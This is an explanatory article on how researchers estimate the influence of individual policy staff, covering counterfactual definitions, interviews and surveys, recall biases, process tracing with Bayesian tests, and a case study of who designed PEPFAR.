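# How to Estimate the Influence of Individual Policy Staff

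## What it means for one member of staff to change a policy

Policy staff are unelected people, such as civil servants, political advisers and legislative aides, who advise, draft or negotiate for a principal. The principal is the elected or appointed person with the authority to decide. Political scientists have disagreed for half a century about how much policy staff change what governments do. The answer matters for democracy, because nobody votes for staff. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to fund or take a policy job, for instance in AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards and government decisions that shape artificial intelligence.

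The office of a US House member is a convenient example because it is small and closely studied. A member may employ up to 18 full-time staff. *Congressional Staff* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) analysed 1,377 job advertisements from House and Senate offices to find out what members want from their staff. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and runs the office and its budget. The legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member on all policy matters. Legislative assistants each cover between one and nine issues, drafting bills and amendments, writing memos and floor statements, and meeting interest groups. Legislative correspondents, who are generally entry-level, answer constituents' letters, do research and track legislation. These titles are only a rough guide, since members divide up the work differently. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji,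 2025) found that the average House aide stays in Congress for just over two years and holds any one title for 1.3 years.

Congressional committees have their own staff, who answer to the chair or to the senior member of the minority party rather than to the whole committee. In parliamentary systems, ministers bring in political advisers, who work alongside the civil service and usually leave when the minister does. Career officials stay regardless of who wins the election. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) counts more than 4,000 of them in Congress alone. These nonpartisan experts write statutory text, estimate what bills will cost and audit how agencies carry out the law.

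Staff write nearly all legislative text. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor and former senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, describes members of Congress as decision-makers who almost never write or edit the text themselves. His account in *The Origins of Legislation* (2015) draws on several interview studies and his own time in the Senate. But writing the text doesn't by itself show influence, because someone who writes every word of a bill may be following instructions on every point that matters. When Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, they found that the aides who help members make policy are often different people from the nonpartisan professionals who write the text.

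### Influence as a difference

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines a lobby group's influence as its ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and most researchers start from this definition. The paper also gives an older definition from the political scientist Jack Nagel, who describes influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. *Studying expert influence* (Christensen 2022) applies Dür's definition to experts, including those inside government bureaucracies, and draws two implications. First, an expert who successfully defends an existing policy against pressure for change has had influence, even though nothing visibly happened. Second, influence requires some autonomy, because a person whose preferences simply mirror someone else's is not shaping the decision according to preferences of her own.

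That second implication is awkward when applied to policy staff. An aide may have no view on a bill but be very good at getting her boss's bills through committee. Under the preference definition she has no influence, even though the law might not exist without her. Similarly, an aide whose drafting error alters the meaning of a clause has changed the policy, even though nobody wanted the change.

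A counterfactual definition covers both cases. It defines an aide's influence as the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the aide not held the post. What the aide wanted is not part of the measurement and matters only in judging whether the change was good. However, nobody can observe what would have happened without the aide.

The phrase "had this person not held the post" also hides an ambiguity, and a great deal turns on it. Suppose that a provision passes with probability 30% if a particular staffer works on it, 10% if her post stands empty, and 25% if the likeliest other candidate holds the post. The vacancy comparison sets her against the empty desk:

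30% − 10% = 20 percentage points.

The replacement comparison sets her against the other candidate:

30% − 25% = 5 percentage points.

The 15-point difference between the two answers is what the office gains by having the likely alternative do the job rather than leaving the post vacant, so it should be credited to the post and not to her. A member of Congress deciding whether to keep the post should use the vacancy comparison, while someone deciding whether to apply for it should use the replacement comparison, at least as a start.

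In a hypothetical set of 100 such provisions, 30 pass with the staffer, 25 with the replacement and 10 with nobody in the post. If the staffer could have passed everything the replacement could, 25 of her 30 successes would have happened without her. She can truthfully describe what she did for each of the 30, but her presence in the job accounts for only five. Her effect relative to the replacement can even be negative. If the replacement could have passed 35, her effect by that comparison would be minus 5 percentage points, but it would still be plus 20 compared with a vacancy.

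When principals praise a member of staff, they are nearly always making a vacancy comparison. Montgomery and Nyhan, in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, quote Senator Mitch McConnell, who told the Senate in July 2013 that his departing deputy chief of staff, Rohit Kumar, had been "indispensable" to three major deals with Vice President Biden, and that none of them could have been done without him. McConnell may well have been right, but he was imagining the negotiations without Kumar, not with the experienced aide he would otherwise have hired. House offices also seem unlikely to leave an important job unfilled for long, since Kao and Ji describe a constant search for staff, with private mailing lists and a preference for people with Capitol Hill experience. The replacement comparison is therefore usually more realistic, but it is harder to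 make, because the 25% in the example depends on somebody who never did the job, and researchers can estimate it only indirectly.

### Why the difference is hard to see

Staff work goes out under other people's names. A bill names its sponsors but not the aides who wrote it, and the same is true of floor speeches and committee reports. A researcher with a complete public record could tell what each office did, but not who in the office did it. Often the work starts outside the office. Sitaraman cites estimates by congressional staff that 25% of first drafts come from the White House and government agencies and 34% from outside groups and policy experts. These are impressions, not counts, but if they are roughly right, more than half of first drafts begin outside Congress.

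Even if policy staff signed their work, signatures would not show how much each person contributed, because they work in teams. An assistant may draft a provision, which the legislative director then negotiates with another office. Committee staff may revise it, legislative counsel put it into statutory language, and an agency's lawyers correct it. If two of these people are each indispensable to the provision, each can claim all of the credit, and the claims add up to 200%. Public records show only the joint product, so estimates of what individual House aides contribute rely on inference, chiefly from how the output of whole offices changes as people move between them.

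Another difficulty is selection, the matching of staff and principals who already agree or are already able. Legislators hire people who think as they do, and people apply to work for legislators they admire. If an aide and a legislator agree on everything, she may have persuaded him, he may have picked her for her views, or both may be following their party. The agreement looks the same in each case. Selection on ability creates a similar problem, since a talented aide who joins a talented legislator will have an impressive record whether or not she added to it.

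The political scientist John Kingdon faced this problem in *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), for which he interviewed House members, their staff and lobbyists about how members decide on particular votes. He found a striking correlation between members' votes and their aides' positions in cases where aides had been involved in the decision. He attributed it largely to hiring and to job-seekers' choices, and thought that staff had little effect on votes except with junior members and those in competitive districts. In the 1989 edition he conceded "the real possibility" that staff influence on votes was greater "now" than his chapter suggested. The word "now" leaves open whether he had misread the 1970s or whether Congress, which had taken on many more staff in the meantime, had changed. He could not tell from his interviews how much of the agreement came from hiring and how much from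 persuasion in either period, because both lead aides and members to agree.

Scholars have disagreed over the same question ever since. Some see aides as extensions of their principals, or "pawns" in Kao and Ji's summary. They argue that because members hire, promote and fire aides, and an aide's career depends on the member's success, she has strong reason to do what the member would have done. Christine DeGregorio found that members give important tasks mainly to loyal, long-serving staff. Sitaraman similarly says that committee staff rarely differ from the chair who hired them. Others see aides as more independent. David Price described them in 1971 as policy entrepreneurs, and Michael Malbin in 1980 called the most powerful of them "unelected representatives". Their argument rests mostly on workload. No member can follow hundreds of proposals closely enough to supervise everything done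 in his name, so he in effect hands over what he cannot supervise. There is also some evidence that members do not always choose aides who share their views. A 1970s study cited by Kao and Ji found representatives who said they paid no attention to an applicant's ideology.

For *Taking the Lead* (2015), Hagedorn surveyed more than 500 current and former aides and did case studies of five offices. She concluded that aides come up with policy ideas and often set the agenda of their office or committee, and that those personally closer to their boss are more likely to do so. Respondents were describing their own importance, so their answers should be discounted somewhat. Closeness may matter because a trusted aide can persuade the member, or because the member gives a free hand to an aide who he already knows will choose what he would have chosen.

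Much of this dispute is about whether staff pull policy away from what the principal wants, which is only one kind of influence. An aide who pursues only her principal's goals can still have a large counterfactual influence if he gets far more of what he wants with her than he would with somebody else.

The last difficulty is that the policy might have been adopted anyway. Researchers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it. If a committee chair, the responsible agency and the main industry group all wanted a clause, the aide who wrote it in may have changed only its wording or date. Dür warns that analysts will tend to overestimate the influence of a group whose position public opinion already supports, and the warning applies to staff who work on popular causes. Analysts can also underestimate influence. An aide who spends a year fighting a bad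 amendment and only partly improves it looks like a failure unless the observer knows how the text would have read without her. An aide who settles the contents of a proposal before publication may leave so little to argue about that she seems to have done nothing.

### Output, content and effects

Studies of staff influence also differ in what they count as a result. Output is the volume of work, such as the number of bills an office introduces. Content is what the policy says. Effects are the policy's consequences, such as changes in air quality or hospital waiting times.

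The amount a staff member drafts can be a poor guide to how much she changes the law. An assistant may draft a dozen bills in a year, but most bills die in committee, and if all of hers do, she has not changed the law. A colleague who spends the same year getting "may" changed to "shall" in one clause of a bill that passes has written almost nothing, but has turned an agency's option into a duty. The effect of that change depends on whether the agency has the money and the will to carry out the duty.

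Most studies examine only output and content. Kao and Ji mainly count the bills that offices introduce, but they also analyze which bills become law and where they fall on a left-right scale. Montgomery and Nyhan look at members' voting patterns and at scores for each member's effectiveness as a legislator. Christensen limits his framework to policy formulation and points out that it misses cases in which experts change how policymakers think without changing a policy. Surveys don't supply what these studies leave out because, as Dür notes, they generally fail to establish what the influence changed in the real world.

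Stopping early makes sense because effects arrive years later, through agencies, courts and budgets, and other causes mix in at each step. But the choice of measure can change the conclusion about influence. Dür discusses a case study of an oil companies' forum that had vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, yet the study still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Dür objects that a group which gets what it wanted should count as highly influential. His argument is stronger if influence is measured by a policy's content. Finding out how much the missing fund mattered to people on a polluted coast would require studying oil spills and compensation claims rather than lobbyists.

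## Asking insiders: interviews and surveys of influence

The most direct way to find out what an aide contributed is to ask people who worked with her. Political scientists call the result attributed influence: influence as judged by participants or observers. They collect these judgments by interviewing people at length about a single decision, or by surveying hundreds of officials with the same questions. Both methods produce opinions about what would have happened without the aide, which nobody observed, so the results depend heavily on who is asked and exactly what they are asked.

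### How an interview study works

A researcher who wants to know whether a particular Senate aide was responsible for a whistleblower protection clause in a new law must first decide whom to interview. Positional sampling means choosing people by the posts they held, such as the sponsor's legislative director, the committee's counsel and the agency's liaison with Congress. It is quick, but it misses the junior assistant who drafted the clause. Reputational sampling means asking well-informed people who was influential, then interviewing those they name. In snowball sampling, the researcher ends each interview by asking for more names. This is good for finding people missing from current directories, such as a staffer who has since left, but it tends to stay within one circle of friends. It therefore helps to start from several places, such as one office in each party and one in the agency.

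Survey researchers normally prefer a random sample because it lets them generalise. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argued for non-random sampling when the aim is to trace how a decision came about, because the researcher needs to interview the few people who took part in it. If six people settled the whistleblower clause and the researcher interviews 50 aides picked at random from 5,000, the chance of reaching even one of the six is about 6%. But researchers who choose people for their involvement can't use the answers to estimate how often aides matter in general.

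An interview usually works best if it starts with the decision and doesn't mention the aide. If the interviewer asks "How did that clause get into the bill?", the witness can bring her up or not, whereas "How important was she?" centers the account on her from the start. Later questions can be narrower, such as who first raised the idea, who objected, what other wordings people considered, and who would have handled it if she had been on leave that month. The last question is about as close as an interview gets to the replacement comparison, although the stand-in for a month may not be the person the office would have hired. The interviewer should also separate what each witness saw from what he heard from others.

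Next the researcher codes the answers, for example by scoring the aide's importance in each interview from 0 (the witness never mentions her) to 3 (the witness says the clause would have failed without her). A second person scores the same transcripts independently. If the two mostly agree, the scoring is consistent, though the witnesses may still be wrong. The researcher then compares witnesses, preferably ones with different interests, such as the sponsor's office and an agency that opposed the clause. Three witnesses who got the story from the same chief of staff count as one source. Researchers who use process tracing also check the interviews against memos, drafts and calendars.

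### What staff report about their own work

John Kingdon used interviews on a much larger scale for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews, in four annual rounds, with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, researchers and others working on federal health and transportation policy. He asked which problems and proposals were occupying them and why, then coded each interview for how important each kind of participant was. He coded congressional staff as very or somewhat important in about 40% of the interviews, compared with about 90% for members of Congress.

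In Kingdon's account, presidents, their appointees and members of Congress largely determine which subjects get attention. Staff, civil servants and academics have more say over the alternatives, the specific proposals from which politicians choose. An interviewer who asks only why a subject came up will therefore hear less about staff than one who asks where the details came from. Kingdon's percentages don't show that staff have less than half the influence of members. They also describe staff as a class, so they can't show whether one aide did more than another.

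Hagedorn argues that earlier scholars gave members of Congress too much credit for setting agendas. She differs from them partly because she defines "agenda" more broadly, to include any idea an office takes up, even signing a letter about crop insurance. In December 2013 and January 2014, she surveyed Washington-based congressional aides who handled policy. Her emails reached 4,952 aides, and 446 gave usable answers, a response rate of 9%. Another 83 replies came from former aides, through a snowball sample that began with 75 of her former colleagues.

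Hagedorn asked aides how often they did particular things on their top issue, because she expected them not to admit to leading their bosses if asked directly. About two-thirds said they were involved in bringing the boss new ideas always or most of the time, and 65% said the boss took their advice on new ideas and acted on it that often. Few reported acting against the boss's wishes, for instance by co-sponsoring a bill that didn't fit his preferences. The average score was 0.68 on a scale of such behaviour from 0 to 16.

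The 65% is hard to interpret as influence because an experienced aide knows what her boss will accept and doesn't bring him the rest. Predicting him can't have been very hard for the 45% of respondents who put themselves and their boss in exactly the same ideological category. The low response rate is another concern. Respondents roughly resembled the full population of policy aides in chamber and type of office, but there is no way to check whether they were similarly influential. Some also had personal reasons for taking part. One, who by then ran a House office, replied because Hagedorn had once helped them get a first job.

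I find her five office case studies more informative, because they show how much the same job can vary.

Hagedorn interviewed 15 people in two House and three Senate offices. In one long-serving senator's office, aides could introduce bills and co-sponsor legislation and only tell the senator afterwards. In another senator's office, a memo had to pass the legislative director and then a group of senior staff before the senator saw it, and most of the aides complained that they had little discretion. An aide who moved from the first office to the second would presumably lose influence without becoming less able. However, she could speak only to staff whom the chief of staff had approved, and she did not interview the members.

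Other researchers ask only about activities. For *The Inter-Executive Activity of Ministerial Policy Advisers in the Government of Canada*, Wilson surveyed senior political advisers who served in ministers' offices in 2012 and 2013. Of the 64 he invited, 34 replied. Two-thirds said that they frequently or very frequently sought support for their minister's policies among political staff in other offices, and a quarter said they did so with other ministers directly. An adviser can probably report how often she does something more accurately than how much it mattered. But a busy adviser may have no influence, and with only 34 respondents, each one shifts a percentage by about three points.

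### Reputation and power

Asking people to rate somebody else removes the temptation to boast. *Public Management in Political Institutions* (Villalobos, Vaughn and Cohen, 2014) used a survey of people who had held senior posts under Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton. Of the 776 who received it, 198 replied. They rated the influence of each White House chief of staff they had worked with from 1 to 7, and nearly two-thirds of the ratings were 6 or 7. Chiefs who got on well with the president scored higher, as did those who often spoke for the administration in public. After allowing for other differences, the most visible chiefs were about 16 percentage points more likely to be seen as influential than the least visible. Visibility may give a chief influence or only make him look influential, and Villalobos and colleagues caution that the ratings do not represent actual influence.

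Another part of the survey suggests how far such ratings can depart from the facts. Respondents also rated each chief's political experience before he took the job, and the researchers compared these ratings with his years of experience. Samuel Skinner had 16 years and scored 4.5 out of 7, while John Podesta had 11 years and scored 6.6. Thomas McLarty had nine years and scored only 2.6. The researchers point out that McLarty's experience, which included time in the Arkansas legislature, was less relevant to the White House, and that may be the whole explanation. But Skinner lasted less than a year as chief, and McLarty failed to bring order to Clinton's White House. Respondents who thought a chief had done badly may have marked down his earlier experience as well. If so, they could easily have marked down his influence too.

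Measuring power by asking people who has it goes back to the sociologist Floyd Hunter. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta, he collected the names of prominent people from civic organisations and other local sources, and a panel of judges cut the list to 40. He then asked people on the list to pick the top leaders among them, and concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, dominated the city's policy. Similarly, the Capitol Hill newspaper *Roll Call* has published an annual list of the 50 most influential staffers. Career advice sometimes mentions staffers' reputations too. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* notes that one Senate chief of staff was nicknamed "the 101st Senator".

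The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a reputation for power is not the same as power. Hunter's respondents could have been repeating what everyone in Atlanta believed, or confusing wealth and status with control over decisions. In a 1958 article, he argued that anyone who claims a group rules must find decisions on which that group disagreed with others and check who won. He applied a version of this test in New Haven for *Who Governs?* (1961), reconstructing decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations to see who had made proposals and who had blocked them. He found that mostly different people prevailed in each field, with the mayor a notable exception.

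Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people also keep issues from coming up, and that Dahl's method misses those issues because it starts from the decisions governments made. Aides can do this on a small scale. In the long-serving senator's office that Hagedorn visited, constituents and outside groups brought their ideas to the staff, and an idea the staffer disliked went no further. Critics replied that "nondecisions" are nearly impossible to study, because there is no end to the things a government has not considered. The problem is more manageable with staff, since somebody usually brought the idea to them, and a researcher can ask lobbyists and constituents what they proposed and who turned them down.

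Dahl's objection to Hunter seems right for judging individual staff. A reputational ranking helps in choosing whom to interview, but many of the people who contribute to a staffer's reputation have never watched that staffer work. However, Dahl's approach takes many interviews to reconstruct even one decision, and the people interviewed have biases too.

### Biases and remedies

People tend to overstate their own part in joint work, and vanity is only one reason. In the 1970s, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much responsibility each spouse had for various household activities. The two shares usually added up to more than 100%, even for some unflattering activities such as causing arguments. Ross and Sicoly attributed this to people remembering their own contributions more easily. An honest aide may therefore overestimate her influence because she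 was present for all of her own work and little of anyone else's.

Interviewing an aide's colleagues helps check her account of her own influence. If four aides each claim 40% of the credit for a bill, their claims total 160%, so at least one of them is overclaiming. The total doesn't show who, and scaling each claim down to 25% would assume that they all exaggerate equally. Colleagues' estimates of each other's share help show who is overclaiming, provided they saw the work.

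Loyalty, by contrast, leads aides to understate their influence. An aide's job is to make her principal look good, and claiming the bill was her own idea does the opposite. Hagedorn, who spent seven years as a Senate aide, thinks that staff mostly play down their role in deference to the boss. She also expects members to give their staff too little credit, since voters want to believe that the person they elected does the work. Farewell speeches are an exception, because praising a departing aide does the member little harm. There is no reason to expect loyalty and self-credit to cancel out, and the balance probably varies from person to person.

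Anonymity makes it safer to be candid, and Hagedorn's respondents insisted on it. But because she didn't know who they were or whom they worked for, she couldn't check whether their bosses had acted on ideas as reported. She also included former aides, who had less pressure to be loyal because they no longer had a job to protect. However, former aides who have become lobbyists may profit from a reputation for past influence.

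Memory also changes once people know how things turned out. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Hindsight can distort estimates of an aide's influence in either direction. A witness who forgets how uncertain a bill's passage was may decide that it would have passed anyway, and give the aide too little credit. Or he may look for the moves that led to success, find hers, and treat them as decisive.

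Interviewing people before the outcome is known avoids much of the distortion caused by hindsight. Kingdon interviewed people every year, so he could hear about proposals before their fate was decided. A researcher could also ask participants at the start to write down how likely a clause is to survive, then compare their later accounts with those forecasts. But people in the middle of a negotiation have good reasons not to talk, and the researcher has to guess which negotiations will be worth following.

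A shortage of witnesses is harder to fix. Christensen notes that surveys of attributed influence suit general questions about a department or policy area better than specific decisions, because typically only a few people know first-hand who influenced a given decision. Everyone else must rely on titles and gossip, which probably favours senior and visible staff over the assistant who found the compromise. Researchers can improve the evidence by asking respondents how they know and discarding hearsay, but this may leave only two or three witnesses, all with a stake in the outcome.

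Failures tend to go unrecorded because aides would rather discuss the bill that passed and researchers usually choose cases where something happened. If an aide worked on ten provisions and the interviews cover only the two that became law, she will look far more effective than she was. Researchers can reduce this bias by listing the provisions before they interview anyone, including those that failed, and asking the same questions about each. Kingdon did something similar when he included failed proposals among his case studies. This only partly corrects the bias, since people remember less about failures and some of the staff involved will have left.

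### What only participants know

Researchers can learn about some kinds of influence only by asking the people involved. Official papers seldom record an option that somebody informally talked the minister out of. They may not show that an aide kept a better idea to herself because she knew the boss would refuse. A participant can also say which objections people took seriously and which they raised for show.

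Wilson added 18 interviews, including one email exchange, to his Canadian survey, and several of them describe work of this kind. One adviser persuaded a counterpart to get him ten minutes with the counterpart's minister so he could brief the minister on a bill before the civil servants did. Others described political staff negotiating a common position when departments were deadlocked. A former chief of staff said that as issues became more detailed, ministers left more of the arguing to their advisers, then stepped in as "nominal peacemakers" to close the deal. The minutes of such a meeting would show two ministers agreeing. A researcher would have to ask someone who was there to learn that the advisers had already settled the terms, and then check that account with the other side's adviser.

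## Process tracing and contribution analysis

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step in the claimed process should have left. If an aide persuaded a minister to change a bill, she must have wanted the change, reached the minister and made the argument, and each of these steps may have left evidence such as a draft, a diary entry or a witness's recollection. The method doesn't need a large sample, so it suits research on one person.

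### The steps to trace

Christensen, adapting Dür, divides the process into five steps. The researcher finds out what the expert and the other participants wanted at the start, whether the expert had access to the decision-makers, how she tried to persuade them, how they responded, and how closely the final decision matched what she wanted.

Suppose the Senate aide with the whistleblower clause wanted it to protect contractors as well as employees. An email from before the drafting began would show her preference. The senator's calendar would show whether she had access to him, and a memo would show what she argued. His notes on the memo, or the next draft of the bill, would show his response. If a draft from before she joined the office already covered contractors, the claim that she got them included fails, however well people remember her fighting for them. The response is usually the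 hardest step to document, since the senator may have read her memo but agreed with it because an agency head had told him the same thing that morning.

When staff have no policy preference of their own, an evaluator can start by recording what only they brought to the decision, such as a cost estimate or a way around a legal problem.

Jacobs warns in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* against looking only at the moment of decision and the people in the room. Beliefs are hard to observe, and politicians have reasons to give public-spirited explanations for their choices, both at the time and in later memoirs. He recommends following an idea over a longer period to see where it came from and who carried it from one institution to another. If the aide brought the contractor rule from her last job at a labour department, it should appear in papers there before anybody in the Senate mentioned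 it. This trail also helps to tell influence from selection, since a senator who already backed that specific rule before she arrived can't have got it from her.

### Four tests

Evidence ranges from barely affecting a claim to settling it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), which differ in how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the aide was decisive, meaning that the law would not include contractors if the most likely other candidate had held her post.

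A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The aide's attendance at a meeting about contractors is an example, since many people attend meetings.

A hoop test looks for evidence that should be there if the claim is true. For example, the staffer must have been in the job before the senator settled the text. If she wasn't, the claim is almost certainly false. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the claim, because many other people were also in their jobs by then.

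A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. An example would be an email in which the senator told a colleague that he had been about to drop contractors, that nobody else had objected, and that her figures changed his mind. Few senators would write such an email even if the claim were true, so not finding one is only weak evidence against it.

A doubly decisive test confirms a hypothesis if passed and rules it out if failed. Researchers rarely have evidence good enough for one, but if the senator settled the matter in one meeting, a full recording might show the staffer changing his mind with an argument that no one else in the office knew.

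The table gives illustrative probabilities for each test and shows what happens to a belief that starts at 20%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

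### Updating on a memo and on praise

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence:

P(claim given evidence) = P(claim) × P(evidence if true) ÷ [P(claim) × P(evidence if true) + P(not claim) × P(evidence if false)]

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% belief that the aide was decisive. In the files he finds a memo by her that contains the final wording and predates every other draft with that wording. He thinks the chance of finding such a memo is 0.6 if she was decisive and 0.1 if she wasn't. Then:

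(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%.

Next, the senator tells him that she was indispensable. The researcher thinks the chance of hearing this is 0.9 if she was decisive, but 0.7 even if she wasn't, because senators praise most of their staff. Starting from the new figure of 60%:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.54 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 66%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often decisive aides leave memos. In this example, the memo is stronger evidence than the praise because it is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while the praise is only about 1.3 times as likely. Praise alone would have raised the probability from 20% to only 24%.

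A failed search is evidence too. If the researcher had looked for the memo and not found it, his belief would have dropped from 20% to 10%. This drop assumes that the office wrote things down and kept them. In an office that settles everything by phone, even an aide with decisive influence would probably leave no memo, so failing to find one should hardly change the researcher's belief.

### Who designed PEPFAR?

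The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is a good case to practise on because a small group designed it in secret and several of them have since described how. President George W. Bush announced it on 28 January 2003 and pledged $15 billion over five years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the pledge included $10 billion of new money for 14 countries, and the plan aimed to prevent 7 million infections and treat 2 million people. According to the SMU Center for Presidential History's *A Global Oral History of PEPFAR*, the programme has since provided over $100 billion, and the State Department credits it with saving more than 25 million lives.

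One of the designers was Mark Dybul, a doctor at the National Institutes of Health who worked for Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist. The Miller Center's *Mark R. Dybul Oral History* contains his account of the year before the announcement. In May 2002 Fauci sent him to help design a $500 million programme to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Bush announced that programme on 19 June, and Josh Bolten, the deputy chief of staff for policy, took Fauci aside the same day and told him to think bigger.

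Dybul had just come back from Uganda, where he had seen two ways of treating people outside the big hospitals. A research centre in Kampala had opened small clinics staffed by nurses, with a doctor visiting once a week. In Tororo, near the Kenyan border, health workers took drugs to patients' homes by motorbike. He told Fauci that the United States could pay to expand what was already there. Fauci asked about a vaccine, and Dybul replied that the White House would not accept a research plan.

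Fauci then raised the treatment idea with a White House aide, who Dybul thinks was Gary Edson, a deputy national security adviser. In July Fauci phoned Dybul, who was on holiday, to say the White House loved it. Dybul drafted the plan by hand on the flight home. By his account, the paper he and Fauci presented soon afterwards already had the targets for treatment, prevention and care, along with a "network model" linking central hospitals to small clinics.

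Other people changed the plan or set its terms. Bush wanted the goals set before the costs and removed Russia, India and China from the list of countries. Robin Cleveland, the budget official responsible for foreign aid, demanded more detail in what Dybul describes as shouting matches. The finance chief at the National Institutes of Health helped Dybul with the spreadsheets. In October, Bolten reviewed the resulting plan with a small group, for which the team had made only eight copies.

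In Statecraft's *How to Save Twenty Million Lives*, Dybul explained that a published estimate of about $1,500 per patient per year covered only brand-name drugs. His team kept that total, but its central cost assumption was that generic drugs would cost $300, leaving $1,200 for clinics, staff and deliveries. He now thinks the team may have given the White House more confidence than the data justified.

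#### Checking the account

Most of this comes from Dybul, so a researcher should check his memory where possible. He recalls a presidential event in May 2003 to press Congress for the law, but Bush's *Remarks on the Global HIV/AIDS Initiative* (2003) date from 29 April. He thinks Bush signed the law in June, but the signing was on 27 May. He says a rural clinic cost about $25,000 to build in one interview and $50,000 to $70,000 in the other. These slips don't change the order of events, but they are a reason to take figures from documents rather than from him.

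Dybul's account also conflicts with that of Jay Lefkowitz, then deputy domestic policy adviser, who published *AIDS and the President* (2009). Dybul says Lefkowitz described sketching the network model on a napkin with Edson, which he calls nonsense because neither man would have known what the model was. He allows that they may have written it down after he explained it to them. Dybul's version is more plausible because the model can be traced to clinics in Uganda that were using it. He had visited them and was phoning them for their costs. Jacobs recommends looking for this kind of trail.

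The two men's accounts of the vaccine may be easier to reconcile. In *Bush's AIDS Legacy*, Sullivan (2009) writes that Lefkowitz, in his article, credited Fauci and Joseph O'Neill, who ran the White House AIDS office, with helping to avoid dead ends such as a vaccine. Dybul remembers arguing against the vaccine when Fauci raised it. The accounts could both be true if Dybul convinced Fauci in private and Fauci then advised the White House, because Lefkowitz would have seen only Fauci's part. In that case, an investigator who interviewed only White House aides would have credited Dybul's work to Fauci, his boss.

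There are plenty of documents to check. *President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief* (Deruiter, 2009), a handover memo for the next administration, includes as an attachment a plan by Dybul dated August 2002, five months before the announcement. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2024-0162-F* (2024) lists 107 items of email between Lefkowitz and Fauci, 78 of them released in full. The library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2024-0161-F* (2024) lists another nine items, between Edson and Fauci, from June to August 2002, including a draft memorandum for the president. Its *Inventory for FOIA Request 2024-0169-F* (2024) covers draft slides and a briefing paper for a meeting on 4 December about the AIDS initiative and the State of the Union address. Dybul says he and Fauci also kept their own copies of the first paper and the binder.

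The emails are easy to misread. Dybul and Fauci drafted many of Fauci's replies together, so Fauci's name on a message doesn't show whose idea it contained. In November, the White House told them that the budget director had rejected the plan and that it was dead. O'Neill later told Dybul that this was a ruse to stop them talking about it. A researcher who found only the rejection in the files could easily misdate the decision.

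#### What the tests show

The claim that Dybul shaped the plan's content passes a hoop test, because he was working on it months before the announcement. The August paper is stronger evidence, but not a smoking gun. It covered tuberculosis and malaria as well as HIV, so someone narrowed it later, and an undated set of slides from 2002 put the cost at $16.5 billion. The first paper, from July, would be better evidence if it contained the final targets and no earlier White House document did. A memo on an international AIDS initiative by Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, could weaken Dybul's claim the most. It is dated 29 May 2002, three weeks before Bolten told Fauci to think bigger, and it covered known treatment methods and what more money could achieve. If it proposed mass treatment in Africa, the White House had the idea before Dybul suggested it, but if it dealt only with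 mothers and babies, it doesn't affect his claim.

Dybul's later appointment to run PEPFAR is straw-in-the-wind evidence that he contributed to its design. It suggests that the White House valued him, but the White House would probably also have valued a competent manager who had contributed little to the design.

The claim that there would have been no large AIDS programme without him is much weaker. Bush had been interested for some time. Johnson writes in *Dr. Condoleezza Rice reflects on why PEPFAR must be preserved* that Bush and Rice were already discussing the epidemic in the Texas governor's mansion, before he was president. The musician Bono lobbied in Washington for two years, but says on the website of ONE, the campaign group he co-founded, that he learned of the $15 billion from television. This suggests he more likely influenced Bush's willingness to act than the details of the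 programme. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence rules out neither.

Another rival explanation is that Bush wanted to soften his image before invading Iraq. This fails a hoop test as an account of how the policy began. The secretaries of state and health were already writing to Bush about how to organise the government's AIDS work in March 2001, and International Information Programs' *Natsios Outlines USAID's Strategy for Battling HIV/AIDS* (2002) dates his first pledge to the Global Fund, an international AIDS fund, to that May. Both came before the attacks of 11 September. Iraq could still have affected the size of the programme or the timing of the announcement.

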